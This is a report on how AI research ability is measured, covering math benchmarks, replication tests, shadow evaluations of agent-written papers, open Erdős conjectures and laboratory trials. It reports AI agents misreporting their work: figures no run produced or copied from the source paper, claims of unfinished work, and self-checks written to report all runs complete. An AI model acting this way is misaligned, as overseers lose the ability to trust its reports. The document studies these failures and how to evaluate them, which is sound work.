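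The two scores come from different versions of the test. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grading program had been rejecting correct answers to one Tier 4 problem and that another problem was badly stated, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In May, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. In June, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) announced a corrected version that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all the problems. Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 41 of the 48 it had used for scoring.

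If a third of the answers in a test's key are wrong, even a perfect mathematician scores only about 67 per cent. Such errors do the most harm near the top of the scale, where they can make progress seem to have stopped. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar.

The corrections can't account for most of the rise. In July 2025 o4-mini solved three of 48 problems. Even if it had also solved all 12 problems that Epoch AI later corrected, its score would have been 15 out of 41, or about 37 per cent.

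Another concern is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI has access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. This access does not seem to have helped much at first, because five of the eight problems that the earlier GPT-5 Pro solved at least once were among the withheld 20. GPT-6 Astra missed so few problems that it must have solved nearly all of the withheld ones that remain.

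The FrontierMath score doesn't measure how well a model writes proofs, and a right answer doesn't guarantee a sound proof. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models that led competitions based on final answers produced few complete and rigorous proofs of Olympiad problems. Models have improved since then, and GPT-6 Astra has helped to prove new results about prime numbers.

### Reproducing published results

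Reproducing a published study involves much more of the research process than answering a question does, because an agent has to work out the method, write the code and correct its mistakes.

The astrophysics benchmark by Ye and colleagues divides 20 papers into 111 tasks, most of them written by an author of the source paper. One of the easiest is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions, and one of the hardest is to rebuild the method a simulation program uses to calculate gravity. The agent gets the data and the paper, with the results blanked out, and has up to six hours. A program marks a numerical answer as right if it falls within a margin set by the paper's author.

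Blanking out the results matters because agents sometimes report figures that no run produced. Ding and colleagues describe such agents, some of which copied the figure from the paper they were supposed to reproduce. A program that compares only the final number would mark the copied figure as correct.

Agents were also unreliable. Ye and colleagues ran each one three times per paper and found that its best attempt was much better than its average. A laboratory could benefit from running an agent several times if it could recognise the best attempt, but in new research there is no original answer to compare the attempts with.

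These were 2025 models, and scores for newer ones depend heavily on how much of a study they have to reproduce. *FrontierChallenge* (2026), which covers shorter scientific workflows, reports best pass rates of 60 per cent in quantum chemistry and 38 per cent in molecular dynamics. The best set-up scored 14 per cent on the harder *PaperBenchX*.

Most replication benchmarks supply the data, but in *ReplicatorBench* (2026) agents must find new data to test 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. The benchmark awards partial credit at 3,128 checkpoints, so an assessor can see whether an agent failed to find suitable data or analysed them badly. Having to find the data makes the task closer to real research, but the agent is still given the claim to test.

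### Engineering

Engineers use computer-aided design (CAD) programs to make precise designs for parts. In BenchCAD, an AI model writes code that produces such designs. *BenchCAD* (2026) describes 17,900 examples from 106 families of industrial parts, about half of which use dimensions from engineering standards. OpenAI reports a score of 95.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

*EngiWorld* (2026) reports very different results. Its 1,301 tasks use 26 professional programs for designing parts, buildings and circuits, simulating them and planning their manufacture. Other software checks the finished files. The best of seven leading models scored 44.7 out of 100. When a task required using several programs together, only 3.6 per cent of runs succeeded. An engineer might have to design a bracket, simulate the stress on it, thicken a weak corner and then update the manufacturing plan, and a mistake at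 any step can ruin the result.

A design can also look right but not work, so *CADEngBench* (2026) checks designs in stages. The program must run and produce the right shape, the part must meet its requirements and behave properly when someone changes a dimension, and a simulation tests it under load. An assessor who used only BenchCAD could conclude that AI had nearly mastered mechanical design, although the score mostly measures one early step. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (2026) cites an October 2026 successor to BenchCAD based on "real engineering work", which suggests that BenchCAD's developers saw the need for harder tasks.

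### How METR calculates a time horizon

A percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks were. METR's time horizon instead expresses a model's ability as the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. The calculation has four steps:

1. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It estimates the time for tasks without usable recordings.
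2. An agent attempts each task several times, and METR scores the attempts, mostly by program.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.
4. The horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50 per cent.

The curve is logistic, which means that it falls in an S-shape as tasks get longer on a logarithmic scale. One way to write it is:

> p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

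Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon and k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If an agent has a horizon of four hours and k is 1, it succeeds at 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is therefore one hour, which may be the more useful figure if failures have serious consequences.

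The horizon is based on how long people take, so the agent in this example may finish a four-hour task in ten minutes. If the agent succeeds at nearly every task in the set, its horizon may be longer than the longest tasks, and the estimate then depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The result also depends on how METR scores runs in which the agent cheats.

METR's tasks come largely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent can do all of this work on a computer and usually finds out quickly whether its code runs. A four-hour horizon in software therefore doesn't mean the agent can do four hours of a chemist's work, which might include judging whether an instrument is faulty. Working time also leaves out waiting, so a battery test that needs three weeks of charging might count as only two hours of a chemist's work, even though a wrong decision at the start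 would waste all three weeks.

An assessor could calculate separate horizons for other fields. Ye and colleagues estimated how long each of their 111 astrophysics tasks would take an expert, and those estimates would be a reasonable place to start. But only four of the tasks are in the longest category, several weeks, so a horizon of that length would be very uncertain.

### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, became saturated in about two years. When it came out in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39 per cent and human experts scored 70 per cent. GPT-5.2 later scored 92 per cent. The table compares GPQA with three other tests, using the scores OpenAI published in September 2026.

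| Model | GPQA Diamond | FrontierMath Tier 4 | BenchCAD | Terminal-Bench, science edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 97.6% | 95.9% | 64.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 87.8% | 84.3% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 83.0% | 83.3% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 73.2% | 82.1% | 30.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 87.8% | 67.5% | 21.4% |

GPT-6 Astra is less than two percentage points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on GPQA but 42 points ahead on Terminal-Bench's science tasks. An assessor who looked only at GPQA would miss the larger improvement. Small differences in the BenchCAD column mean little because the Claude scores come from a modified version of the test.

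The main tests of AI research have aged in a similar way. On MLE-bench, for example, scores rose steeply between 2024 and 2026. METR used RE-Bench to compare agents with human experts on machine-learning research problems, and now uses some of those problems to estimate time horizons. In PaperBench, agents try to reproduce whole machine-learning papers, and graders use rubrics based on the views of the papers' authors. Ding and colleagues list several newer replication tests, including MLReplicate, which uses outstanding conference papers and grades the outcome.

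Replacement tests may not last long either. The best score on Terminal-Bench's science edition rose from 30 to 64.6 per cent between August and September 2026. An assessor who wants to follow progress for several years therefore needs tasks much harder than current models can do, along with some easier ones so that weaker systems don't all score zero.

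## Tests of open-ended research

Harder questions with known answers would delay saturation, but they still wouldn't test the part of research where nobody can look up whether a result is right. To test that part, an assessor has to give a system an open question and find another way to judge its work. Conferences judge new work through peer review, so some developers have submitted AI-written papers to them.

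### AI-written papers in peer review

In 2025, Sakana AI sent three manuscripts by its system AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The same year, the company Intology reported that ACL, a major conference on language technology, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. People had helped prepare that manuscript and reply to the reviewers.

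Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that getting a paper accepted is weak evidence of research ability. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted ones. NeurIPS also doesn't expect reviewers to check every technical detail.

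AI systems can write papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many and announce only those accepted. If each paper had a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted. An assessor should therefore ask how many papers the developer submitted and how many it wrote and discarded.

### Shadow evaluations

In a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the research question from an unpublished study, and the study's authors judge the result. The agent can't look up the findings, and the judges have already spent months on the question. Kirgis and colleagues tried this with two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One is about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other is about how to detect when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike what it received before.

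The papers' authors wrote out the question without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budget. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credits, separate credits for GPUs (the chips that run AI experiments) and web access. It could delegate work to subagents and send its drafts to AI reviewers. People fixed a software bug, added the sixth day as an extension and asked for a clearer rewrite, but otherwise did not intervene.

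The authors then scored the agents' papers as they would a conference submission:

| Criterion | Personas | Data in tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents' main problem was not a lack of technical skill. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the runs, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

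The agents went wrong when they had to decide which ideas deserved more work. The personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods. It tried one, got some basic positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent used small or artificial tests to rule out six approaches within 14 hours, and then argued that no detector of the required kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

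Neither agent started again when its approach failed. Their AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. These results therefore do not show that AI systems can recognise poor research before they can do good research.

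R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000, so lack of money doesn't explain the results either. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software. This agent used all its credits in just over two days and found more realistic data, but it also ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution.

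The study has serious limits. It covers only two papers, so it can't give a reliable success rate. The reviewers, who are also co-authors of the evaluation, knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Stephan Rabanser, a member of the evaluation's core team, co-wrote the original paper about data in tables. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of the organisers acknowledge that they are known for their position in the debate on self-improving AI, and say they would like people who disagree with them to join the core team.

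There is also no human comparison. The original authors worked for months, and nobody knows how good a paper they could have written in six days. An assessor could ask a second human team to try, then give the original authors both papers to grade without saying which was which. This would be expensive, but it would provide a comparison and reduce the graders' bias.

The agents had to produce a paper, which may have pushed them towards publishing a weak negative result. An assessor should let a system report that it found nothing worth publishing, since recognising when this is the case is part of good research. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Claude Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research.

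### Conditions that scientists write in advance

Another method is to ask experts what a good answer to a research question would have to establish before any system attempts it. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, used this method with 10 scientists, most of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Nine agents each attempted all 15, producing 135 papers.

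About half of the tasks are exploratory. In one, the agent has to find out how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its results become useless, so it must decide which experiments would answer the question. In others, the agent has to find a better method, such as a more efficient way of choosing the next measurement in an experiment. An early draft of that task required improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions. The edited version defined the best outcome as matching the accuracy of the existing methods with at most half the measurements on at least four of the five.

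Claude Opus 5 drafted the instructions and marking rubrics from the scientists' proposals, and the scientists then made 112 edits. The agents could see every condition they had to meet. They also had the original paper with its code and data, access to the web and no time limit. They had eight powerful GPUs for six of the tasks and a 32-processor machine for the rest. If an agent stopped before its paper was complete, the researchers restarted it up to five times.

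A paper had to pass three checks. Its claims had to match the logs and code, it had to include everything the task required, and it had to meet the scientist's conditions for success. To pass a check, a paper had to pass every item in it. GPT-6 Astra marked each paper four times, and a paper passed an item only if it did so in at least three of the four markings.

| Agent | Claims match the evidence | Complete | Meets the scientist's conditions | Passes all three |
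|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Six other agents | 0 of 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the 135 papers succeeded. One paper by GPT-6 Astra passed the first two checks, but it did not meet the scientist's conditions.

The strict marking makes the agents look more alike than they are. If a paper needed only 90 per cent of the items in each check, GPT-6 Astra would pass the first check 13 times, the second eight times and the third four times. Five of the nine agents would still never meet the scientists' conditions. Poor records also explain much of the failure. In 128 papers, required files, such as a plan timestamped before the experiments, were missing or inadequate. A good human paper might well lack some of these files too, so the 83 papers that missed the scientific targets are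 better evidence of limited research ability.

The 114 papers that failed the first check are a strong reason for caution about relying on an agent's report. Of these, 90 didn't match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent hadn't completed. A single discrepancy was enough to fail a paper, so this doesn't mean that 114 papers were fraudulent. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in agents' papers, recommends establishing that such reports are fit for use before basing decisions on them.

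Claude Opus 4.8 failed this check on all 15 of its papers, whereas Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented results in the two it wrote for them. One possible reason is that Kirgis and colleagues told the main agent to double-check its subagents. The main agent caught five false or invented results this way. The two teams also looked for different things, since Lee and colleagues counted careless discrepancies as well as deception.

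Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions to find out what had gone wrong. In 58 of them the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions at two sizes but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a checking program that used the same incomplete schedule, so the program reported that all 41 runs were finished. In 34 submissions an agent noticed that it had missed a goal but didn't try something else, much like the agents in the shadow evaluations.

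One weakness of the marking is that GPT-6 Astra marked its own papers and gave them the highest scores. To check the marking, the scientists read papers by three other models without knowing which model had written each one. GPT-6 Astra agreed with all 41 of their criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal, but with only about two-thirds of the criticisms about quality and impact that the rubrics covered. The check did not include GPT-6 Astra's own papers. Because it was based on criticisms, it also gives little evidence about whether GPT-6 Astra would recognise an excellent paper.

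### Hidden methods with a measurable result

In a rediscovery test, the assessor knows a better method but does not tell the system what it is. The system has to find that method or another that works as well, and a program measures the improvement. The task is open-ended, but it has a clear score and at least one known solution.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a test of this kind with 18 models. The task was to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as few steps as possible. Prime Intellect gave the agents a training program that needs 3,290 steps and told them a better method existed. The latest record claim in the public competition was 2,600 steps. Runs lasted up to eight days on eight GPUs, or about 1,500 GPU-hours.

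An assessor could report how much of the gap between the starting method and the best known one an agent closes:

> share of the gap closed = (starting steps − agent's steps) / (starting steps − best known steps)

An agent that got down to 2,945 steps would close half the gap, because it would save 345 of a possible 690 steps. An agent that scored above 100 per cent would have found a better method than the best one known.

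The main weakness is that a model may have seen earlier winning ideas in its training data, because the competition is public. A test that removes the key method from a published paper and asks an agent to fill the gap has the same problem. A university or company could instead use a method it has not yet published, and cut off the agent's web access during the test. Even then, knowing that a better method exists makes the task easier than ordinary research, where a scientist may spend months looking for a method that doesn't exist.

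A measurable result can also help when nobody knows the best answer. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gave an agent 11,000 GPU-hours to find a better mixture of training data for a small model that handles images and text. The company's own researchers had used more than 200,000 GPU-hours on comparisons and experiments, and the model scored 58.8 per cent with their best mixture. The agent raised the score to 62.8 per cent. It also questioned some of the researchers' earlier findings and found flaws in the benchmarks.

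This agent did much better than those in the shadow evaluations, probably because it had a number to improve in every experiment. People had already chosen the model, the training code and the measure of success. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended questions, so an agent that succeeds under these conditions could still be very useful to an AI company, and the shadow evaluations don't settle whether AI research is a good early-warning field.

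### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Unsolved mathematical problems have no known answer that could leak, and a computer can sometimes check a solution. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the influential twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 that were open in August 2026. He included only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal, though he calls the selection personal and subjective.

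Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It cannot use the web, but it can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. To succeed, it must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

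One of the two solutions concerns sets of n positive whole numbers. Adding every pair in a set gives a list of sums, and some number of different primes divide at least one of those sums. GPT-6 Astra proved that the smallest possible number of such primes grows faster than the logarithm of n.

Adamczewski and Bloom also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets, in which GPT-6 Astra solved three more conjectures. One, open since 1931, concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which every subset has a different total, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. If the set consists of the first n powers of two, its largest number is half of 2^n. Erdős believed that the largest number could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fraction of 2^n, however small, some set has a largest number below it.

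That solution cost $405, so it would not have counted under the $300 limit. The main run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. All attempts together solved five conjectures and cost more than $220,000, or more than $44,000 per conjecture. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the five every time it tried, but solved two others in only one of three attempts. A single attempt can therefore miss a conjecture the model is able to solve.

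A fixed list of problems also shows how often a system fails, which a developer's announcement may leave out. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra had produced ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician, told Quanta Magazine that such models were "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". But eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI had also tried other major problems without success, and had not disclosed how many there were, how much people had helped, or what the failed attempts had cost.

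By 29 October, when the test was only a few months old, people and AI systems had solved a quarter of its open conjectures (17 of 68), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs that month. The 17 include solutions by anyone at any cost, so the figure isn't comparable with the two that GPT-6 Astra solved in the main run.

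OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include formal proofs in Lean. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, came from the same model. An assessor should not count that claim, or any manuscript without a formal proof, as an established result until specialists outside OpenAI have confirmed it.

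Refereeing the 722 manuscripts could take a long time. First Proof, another test of AI in mathematics, uses problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they haven't published, much like a shadow evaluation. In its second round, 30 experts refereed 39 AI-written proofs without knowing who or what had written them. At least one system passed on 7 of the 10 problems. At the same ratio of referees to proofs, the 722 manuscripts would need about 555 referees.

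OpenAI has made a mistake of this kind before. In October 2025, one of its vice presidents claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. A proof checker would not have caught this, because it checks whether a proof is valid, not whether it is new.

### Why proofs are faster to judge than experiments

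A mathematical proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion. Lean checks that every step follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms, so readers don't have to trust the author. Epoch AI also uses a program called Comparator to check that the agent has proved the intended conjecture. It rejects a proof that assumes the result or changes a definition to make the conjecture trivially true. The check runs outside the agent's workspace, so the agent can't tamper with it.

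A paper about a new battery only reports the evidence, so a program can't establish by reading it whether the cells lasted 1,000 cycles or whether someone weighed the salt correctly. Another team has to make new cells and test them. If each cycle of charging and discharging takes four hours, 1,000 cycles take about five and a half months.

Research that uses only computers falls in between. A grader can compare a plasma physicist's paper with the code and logs, or rerun the simulation. But an expert still has to judge whether the simulation represents the right physics.

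Fast checking makes failure cheap as well. When GPT-6 Astra failed to solve 66 conjectures, no mathematician had to read 66 bad proofs.

A proof checker verifies only whether a proof is correct. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem and decide whether the result matters. Bloom has written informal explanations of GPT-6 Astra's solutions but says mathematicians have not yet properly digested them. The model also disproved one conjecture six times, and on a first look those disproofs seem to contain three distinct arguments.

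Requiring formal proofs can also make a system look weaker than it is. A model might find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean, especially if it first has to recreate standard results that Lean's library lacks. Some problems are hard to express in Lean at all. A benchmark can instead ask for a concrete object that a program can test, such as a graph with certain properties. Another Epoch AI benchmark does this with 50 open problems, but Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40 per cent of them have no solution of the required kind. Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because the checking programs couldn't reliably recognise correct answers.

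### Choosing a design

The best design depends on what the assessor can afford and which kind of error would matter most.

| Design | Cost of an attempt | Secrecy of the answer | Grader bias | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Low for the developer; takes reviewers' time | Usually no known answer | Reviewers may not know the source, but their decisions vary | Often undisclosed |
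| Shadow evaluation, Kirgis and colleagues | Up to $3,000 in model credits, plus GPUs and days of expert time | Only the original authors know it | High, since graders know the source and have their own answer | Two main runs and one repeat |
| Conditions set in advance, Lee and colleagues | About 14 hours of agent time and 28 minutes of marking, on average | No known answer | A model marks its own papers as well as others | 135 papers on 15 problems |
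| Hidden method, Prime Intellect | Up to eight days on eight GPUs | Weak, because the competition is public | Low, since a program measures the result | 18 models on one task |
| Formal proof, Adamczewski and Bloom | Up to $300 | No known answer until someone solves the problem | Very low in checking, but one person chose the problems | 340 attempts by five models |

Formal proofs are best for frequent testing because each attempt takes few resources and the marking is reliable. But they cover only mathematics and don't test whether the system can choose a question. For other computer-based sciences, the method of Lee and colleagues allows many more trials than shadow evaluations do. Its conditions should separate essential scientific results from paperwork, and a model from a different developer should do at least some of the marking.

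Shadow evaluations make more sense once a system passes these cheaper tests. The experts can then look for faults that nobody thought to put in a rubric, such as a pointless experiment or a conclusion that goes far beyond the evidence. The team behind the first two evaluations spent over a hundred hours reading the logs. Each question is also usable only until its paper becomes public, so the assessor needs a steady supply of unpublished studies.

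An assessor should also repeat the tests when new models come out. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra by November 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) lists a report in which the organisation gave six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, real tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

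## Tests of laboratory work and technology development

Laboratory work and product development usually involve more people and equipment than proving a theorem. A good result may depend as much on a skilled technician or an expensive robot as on the AI system, so an assessor has to measure how far a project got and record what people, equipment and the AI system each contributed.

### A randomised trial with beginners

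*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helped people with little or no laboratory experience do laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 participants to work with or without AI on five tasks modelled on a virology workflow.

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All 153 participants had the internet, but only 77 could use AI models, and AI tools were blocked for the other 76. The AI group could use any leading model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally stop dangerous requests. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. They then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, knowing what each task had to achieve but not how to do it. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group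 had produced them.

Hong and colleagues' main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing three core tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI held anyone back, and with so few successes in either group, it is also poor evidence that AI didn't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 per cent.

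Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. They estimated that AI makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. At that rate, if 20 out of 100 beginners would succeed without AI, about 28 would succeed with it.

The 95 per cent interval around that estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true number with AI could plausibly be from 15 to 52 out of 100. Under the statistical model, the probability that AI helps at all is about 86 per cent. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the outcome they had chosen beforehand. The upper end of the interval is probably the most useful part of the estimate, because it makes a very large benefit from those AI models unlikely.

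The groups differed more clearly in partial progress. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. An assessor who expects few people to finish a project should therefore decide beforehand which intermediate steps to count.

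The trial measured how much beginners could get out of AI, and experts might get much more. Forty per cent of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a hand movement than to follow a description of it. The models also made mistakes in the most analytical task, and a beginner may not notice a wrong answer that a specialist would reject. A better trial of broad research capability would recruit trained scientists and give them a development problem, such as making a battery last longer.

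These results also apply only to mid-2025 models. GPT-5, the newest model participants used for any length of time, became available about two weeks before the trial ended. An assessor should look for trials with current models before relying on the figure of 1.42, and should design any new trial to be cheap to repeat.

### Programming a robot dog, twice

Anthropic has repeated one of its physical tests, with very different results. In August 2025 it randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four and allowed only one team to use Claude. Each team had one day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with their own program, and finally without human control.

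In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the team with Claude completed seven of eight robot tasks, and the team without Claude completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors, because the internet offered several methods and some false information about them. The team without Claude was faster at some things, including writing its control program, although that program was harder to use. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

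With one team in each condition, nobody can separate the effect of Claude from the effect of having better programmers. The organisers also gave the team without Claude a hint about the connection, which probably made Claude's advantage look smaller. But the participants used Claude every day at work, so working without it may have slowed them more than it would slow people who had never relied on it. An assessor could set a rule for hints in advance, for instance that any team stuck for an hour gets the same written hint and a time penalty.

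Anthropic had two human teams attempt a set of tasks with a robot, one team with Claude's help and one without. Before that experiment, it checked whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the tasks alone, and the model failed to connect to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the four tasks that both teams had finished, taking an average of 9 minutes and 35 seconds across three trials. The team with Claude had needed 181 minutes for those tasks, and the team without it 361 minutes.

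A researcher plugged the laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction, approved commands and told Claude when to go on to the next task. The researcher contributed only labour and permission, so the ideas came from Claude. But Claude could not fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball, then pushed the ball with too little control. People using the manufacturer's controller had learned to nudge the ball back by watching it and correcting their mistakes. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that did fetch the ball, so the task was possible with that robot.

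The change from failed connections to success every time matters more than the speed comparison, because software can always type faster than people. The tasks also covered only part of robotics. Ilie and colleagues point out that the tasks involved no low-level control of the robot's movements, and Claude did not design or modify any hardware. To test robotics research, an assessor could ask a model to develop a new gripper or a new way for a robot to walk. The assessor should also use an unfamiliar robot, since later models may have been trained on Anthropic's account of this one.

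### Laboratories that a model directs

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, built a self-driving laboratory by connecting GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated equipment. The goal was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using the contents of cells instead of living cells. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that the main limit in much of the life sciences is how quickly researchers can run, revise and repeat experiments.

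According to R&D World, GPT-5 analysed the data, formed hypotheses and designed the next experiments, while the machines handled the liquids, kept the samples at the right temperature, measured the results and sent the data back. The machines ran 36,000 experiments in six months, or about 200 a day. SynBioBeta reports that the cost of the ingredients for a standard test protein fell from $698 to $422 per gram. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* also reports a 27 per cent increase in protein per litre.

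People chose the problem and the measure of success, and they built the laboratory and its link to GPT-5. R&D World reports that human intervention after that was minimal. An assessor would need a more exact account of what people did, because refilling a bottle contributes much less than noticing that a whole family of experiments is pointless.

The 40 per cent saving also doesn't show how much GPT-5 contributed. Any sensible method might find a cheaper recipe given 36,000 attempts. An assessor could give the same laboratory and the same number of experiments to GPT-5, a standard optimisation program and a team of biochemists. If GPT-5 reached $422 after 5,000 experiments and the optimisation program needed 30,000, the model's reasoning would have contributed a great deal. If both needed about the same number, most of the saving would have come from the robots' capacity to run so many experiments.

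The figures also don't cover the whole cost, because they count the ingredients of the reaction but not the equipment, the staff or the model itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the project's limitations significant. One limitation is that a recipe that suits one test protein may work badly for another. To check for this, the assessor could choose several other proteins after the model has submitted its final recipe and measure the saving again.

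It also helps if the laboratory that tests a result had no part in producing it. Anthropic used its research tool, Claude Science, to design small proteins that attach to target proteins, which is how many medicines work. Two outside companies then made and tested the designs. According to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*, 23 to 27 per cent of the designs worked when a model handled all 15 targets in one session, compared with 10 to 15 per cent in a typical project.

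Outside testing makes it much harder for a developer to fool itself about whether a design works, but it doesn't show where the design came from. Some of the targets came from public design contests, and in four of the six, Claude had access to the human entries, though Anthropic told it not to use them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that the results have not been through outside peer review.

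### Establishing who made a discovery

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reports that Claude found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system has repeats that resemble those in CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Nobody yet knows what the new system does.

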